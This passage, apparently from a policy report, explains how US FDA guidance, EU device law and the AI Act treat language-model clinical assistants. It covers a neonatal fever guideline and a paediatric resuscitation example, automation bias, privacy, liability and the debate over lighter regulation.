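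The more important change is that the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements for software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every condition except the third. All software that gives a single answer is still legally a device because it fails the third condition. The new passage on automation bias omits the earlier warning about single answers.

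Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, but others saw a bigger change. The National Law Review notes that the FDA had defended its 2022 position as recently as January 2025, when it rejected a formal petition against that position. Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) describes it as unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

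The FDA defines automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of commission and omission, and states that it increases in situations requiring urgent action. The only source it cites for the increase is a 2004 paper from an aerospace conference. The clinical evidence, mainly the countdown experiment with pathology staff, is less clear. The rule on urgent software does not depend on whether urgency increases automation bias, because a doctor who has no time to open the guideline cannot review the basis of the advice.

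### A fever guideline and a resuscitation

Consider two assistants. The first quotes the fever guideline for the 24-day-old girl and lists the options it allows. The second listens to a resuscitation and tells the team which drug to give now. The FDA has not ruled on either, but its conditions and examples suggest these results:

| Condition | Fever guideline | Resuscitation |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Met, if it uses single readings and laboratory results | Failed, if it analyses the monitor |
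| Medical information | Met | Met only if it works from notes or speech rather than the monitor |
| Recommendations | Met, if it lists the options | Failed, because it gives a directive |
| Independent review | Met, if the doctor has time and can see the source | Failed, because the team has no time |

The first assistant is probably not a device, because the FDA's examples of exempt software include tools that match a patient's details to clinical guidelines. A tool used in an emergency setting can also be exempt, since the agency exempts standard order sets for admission to critical care.

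Small design changes could alter whether the assistant counts as a device. A single temperature or heart rate is medical information, but the FDA treats hourly heart rates and oxygen levels as a pattern. So an assistant that read those from the baby's record to look for deterioration would be a device.

The wording of the answer also matters. If the girl's blood markers are normal, the guideline allows a lumbar puncture but does not require it. An assistant that replied only "no lumbar puncture" would give a directive where two options are appropriate, so the FDA's new leniency should not apply. The leniency could apply to advice about a baby aged 15 days, because the guideline recommends the procedure at that age whatever the blood tests show.

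It is harder to say when a decision becomes time-critical, as the FDA sets no limit in minutes. It would regulate software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, but not software that predicts the long-term risk. It also regulates software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. A fever assistant that only quotes the rules gives the doctor something to read while waiting for blood results. It would be much closer to the sepsis alarm if it also identified a particular baby as probably having sepsis.

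The resuscitation assistant is clearly a device. The FDA regulates similar software that judges whether the heart drug digoxin has poisoned a patient and recommends the antidote. The leniency for single answers does not apply, even if only one drug is right, because the software also fails the fourth condition.

All this depends on the use the vendor intends. A vendor can label an assistant as a reference tool for non-urgent decisions, and a doctor can still open it between two doses of adrenaline, even though nobody would have reviewed it for emergency use. A department therefore needs to read the intended use in the labelling and tell staff which questions fall outside it.

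### Device classes and oversight in the European Union

European law has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can check. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating patients. An assistant that applies a guideline to a particular baby probably meets this definition, although a simple search of a document library does not.

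The European Commission describes four classes of device: I (low risk), IIa (low to medium), IIb (medium to high) and III (high). Rule 11 of the regulation puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Missed meningitis can kill, so the fever assistant could be in class III on a strict reading. An American vendor, however, might sell the same product without any review.

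Devices in class IIa and above need assessment by an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body. As Hogan Lovells explains, AI devices that need this assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act.

Article 14 of that Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

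Making users aware of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their training. A manufacturer could put a warning about the bias on every screen without improving anyone's decisions. Enabling users to interpret and reverse the output places greater demands on the design, because a doctor can't sensibly reverse advice without seeing where it came from.

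Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms that medical devices are in the second group, whose date is a year later than originally planned. The Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, so triage software may face the earlier date.

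The amendment also softened a duty on hospitals. They originally had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough, and now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

The 2028 date may never apply to medical devices, because the Commission has proposed, in a separate reform of device law, moving them to another part of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a later legal act required it. RAPS reports that the Commission also wants to change Rule 11 so that software with limited impact on patients is not put in too high a risk class.

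On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned the same day that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members would also lose work if there were fewer checks. The reform is not yet law, so AI devices in class IIa and above remain high-risk, with duties that start in August 2028.

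Neither system covers hospitals in Great Britain, where the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical software. Those regulations were written long before language models and also depend on the purpose the manufacturer intends.

### Professional guidance, consent and children's data

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health says that people should remain in control of medical decisions. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which include the models behind most assistants, warns that automation bias can lead professionals to overlook errors they would otherwise have noticed. Neither the principle nor the warning specifies how long a department should spend checking an assistant's output or who should check it.

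The readiness report from the American College of Emergency Physicians and the American Academy of Pediatrics is more practical. It covers precalculated doses and upper dose limits in prescribing software, which protect a child even when nobody has time for review.

The Academy's long-standing policy is that clinicians should never withhold or delay urgent treatment for a child because they have trouble obtaining consent. The policy concerns treatment and predates language models. Doctors do not usually ask parents about the books they consult before a lumbar puncture, and looking up a guideline with an assistant is not very different. The case for telling parents is stronger when the assistant sends their child's details outside the hospital, and a hospital that studies the tool on patients may need parents' consent for the research.

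Leaving out the child's name may not be enough to protect privacy. "24 days old", typed on a known date, reveals the date of birth, which is an identifying detail under American privacy rules. Yet the assistant needs the age in days to choose the right rule. A hospital can resolve this with an approved tool, provided under a contract that controls what the vendor does with the data. American hospitals generally need such a contract before a vendor handles identifiable patient information, and a doctor who uses a personal account may bypass it. EU data protection law gives health data extra protection and recognises that children need particular care.

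### Who answers for harm

Courts generally judge clinicians by what a reasonably competent colleague would have done in the same circumstances. Neither following an assistant's advice nor overriding it therefore determines by itself whether a clinician was negligent. The details vary between countries, and courts have had little time to apply these principles to language models.

A nurse who injects 1.2 mg of adrenaline into a 12 kg child because a language-model assistant displayed that dose would have a weak defence, since the dose is too high even for an adult. The case is less clear for a doctor who skips a 24-day-old's lumbar puncture because the assistant cited a genuine guideline but used the wrong age band. A court might ask whether a careful doctor would have opened the guideline and noticed the error, and whether there was time to do so.

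A doctor who overrides correct advice faces a different risk, because if the child is harmed, the log will contain both the right answer and the doctor's rejection of it. A doctor who followed wrong advice can at least cite the tool's advice in their defence. Clinicians who worry about being sued may therefore defer to an assistant even when their bedside findings give them good reason not to. Recording the finding that led to an override would help the next clinician and the doctor's defence.

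Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence. They may also be liable for their own decisions, such as leaving an expired protocol in the document store or using an assistant for emergencies that its labelling excludes.

An American vendor avoids device review partly because its software lets clinicians check the advice instead of relying primarily on it. After an injury, the vendor could use the same feature to help shift the blame, arguing that the doctor was supposed to check.

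The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes this defence harder. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so assistants already on sale may remain under the older national rules.

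### A duty without time

Suppose a doctor asks a language-model assistant 30 questions in an eight-hour shift, and properly checking each answer takes two minutes, or an hour in total. If the hospital's policy requires these checks but the rota doesn't allow time for them, the doctor will skip most of them and still be responsible for them. The policy will not make patients safer, even though the hospital can show it to an inspector.

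The AI Act only partly addresses the lack of time to review advice in an emergency. Article 26 will require hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, although a regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the support. The FDA addresses the problem more directly. It assumes that nobody can review advice in an emergency, so it regulates the software instead. A cleared device can still be wrong, however, and clearance does not give the resuscitation team more time to check its advice.

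A hospital could test whether its duty to review is realistic by timing a sample of checks during busy shifts. If staff can't finish them, the hospital has to free up time or restrict the assistant to questions whose answers they can check quickly.

### The case for lighter rules

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance argued it had added conditions without a clear basis in the statute and held back useful software. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In Europe, the trade association MedTech Europe argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that device law already requires proof of clinical validity and monitoring after sale, so a second assessment of the AI would duplicate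 work without making patients safer.

The argument about access is stronger than the one about paperwork. An assistant could help most in general departments, where staff may rarely see a sick newborn. Unaided clinicians make mistakes too, and a rule that delays a good assistant prolongs the period in which mistakes it could prevent still happen. Suppose clinicians make a serious error in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and an assistant would reduce this to 16. If hospitals see 50,000 such cases a year, a one-year delay would result in 200 avoidable errors.

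However, the calculation works only if the assistant reduces errors in those cases. If it is good with adults but raises the error rate in newborns from 20 to 24 per 1,000, releasing it a year early adds 200 errors over the same number of cases. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult included too few infants to show whether it reduces errors for them. Nobody can know whether early release would prevent or add errors in young children until the assistant has been tested on them.

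The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) is wary of loosening the law. It asked for stable legislation and more guidance for industry "without changing current frameworks". MedTech Europe answers such worries by arguing that moving devices to another part of the AI Act would leave oversight intact under device law. That may be true of clinical testing, but it is less convincing for automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act names.

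Strict rules also have a drawback if they leave hospitals without an approved assistant, because doctors can then turn to a public chatbot on their phones, as some emergency physicians already seem to do. Regulators could make this less likely by quickly approving simple guideline-search tools, while requiring vendors to publish results for each age group, so that a vendor that had never tested its product on newborns would have to say so before a hospital bought it.
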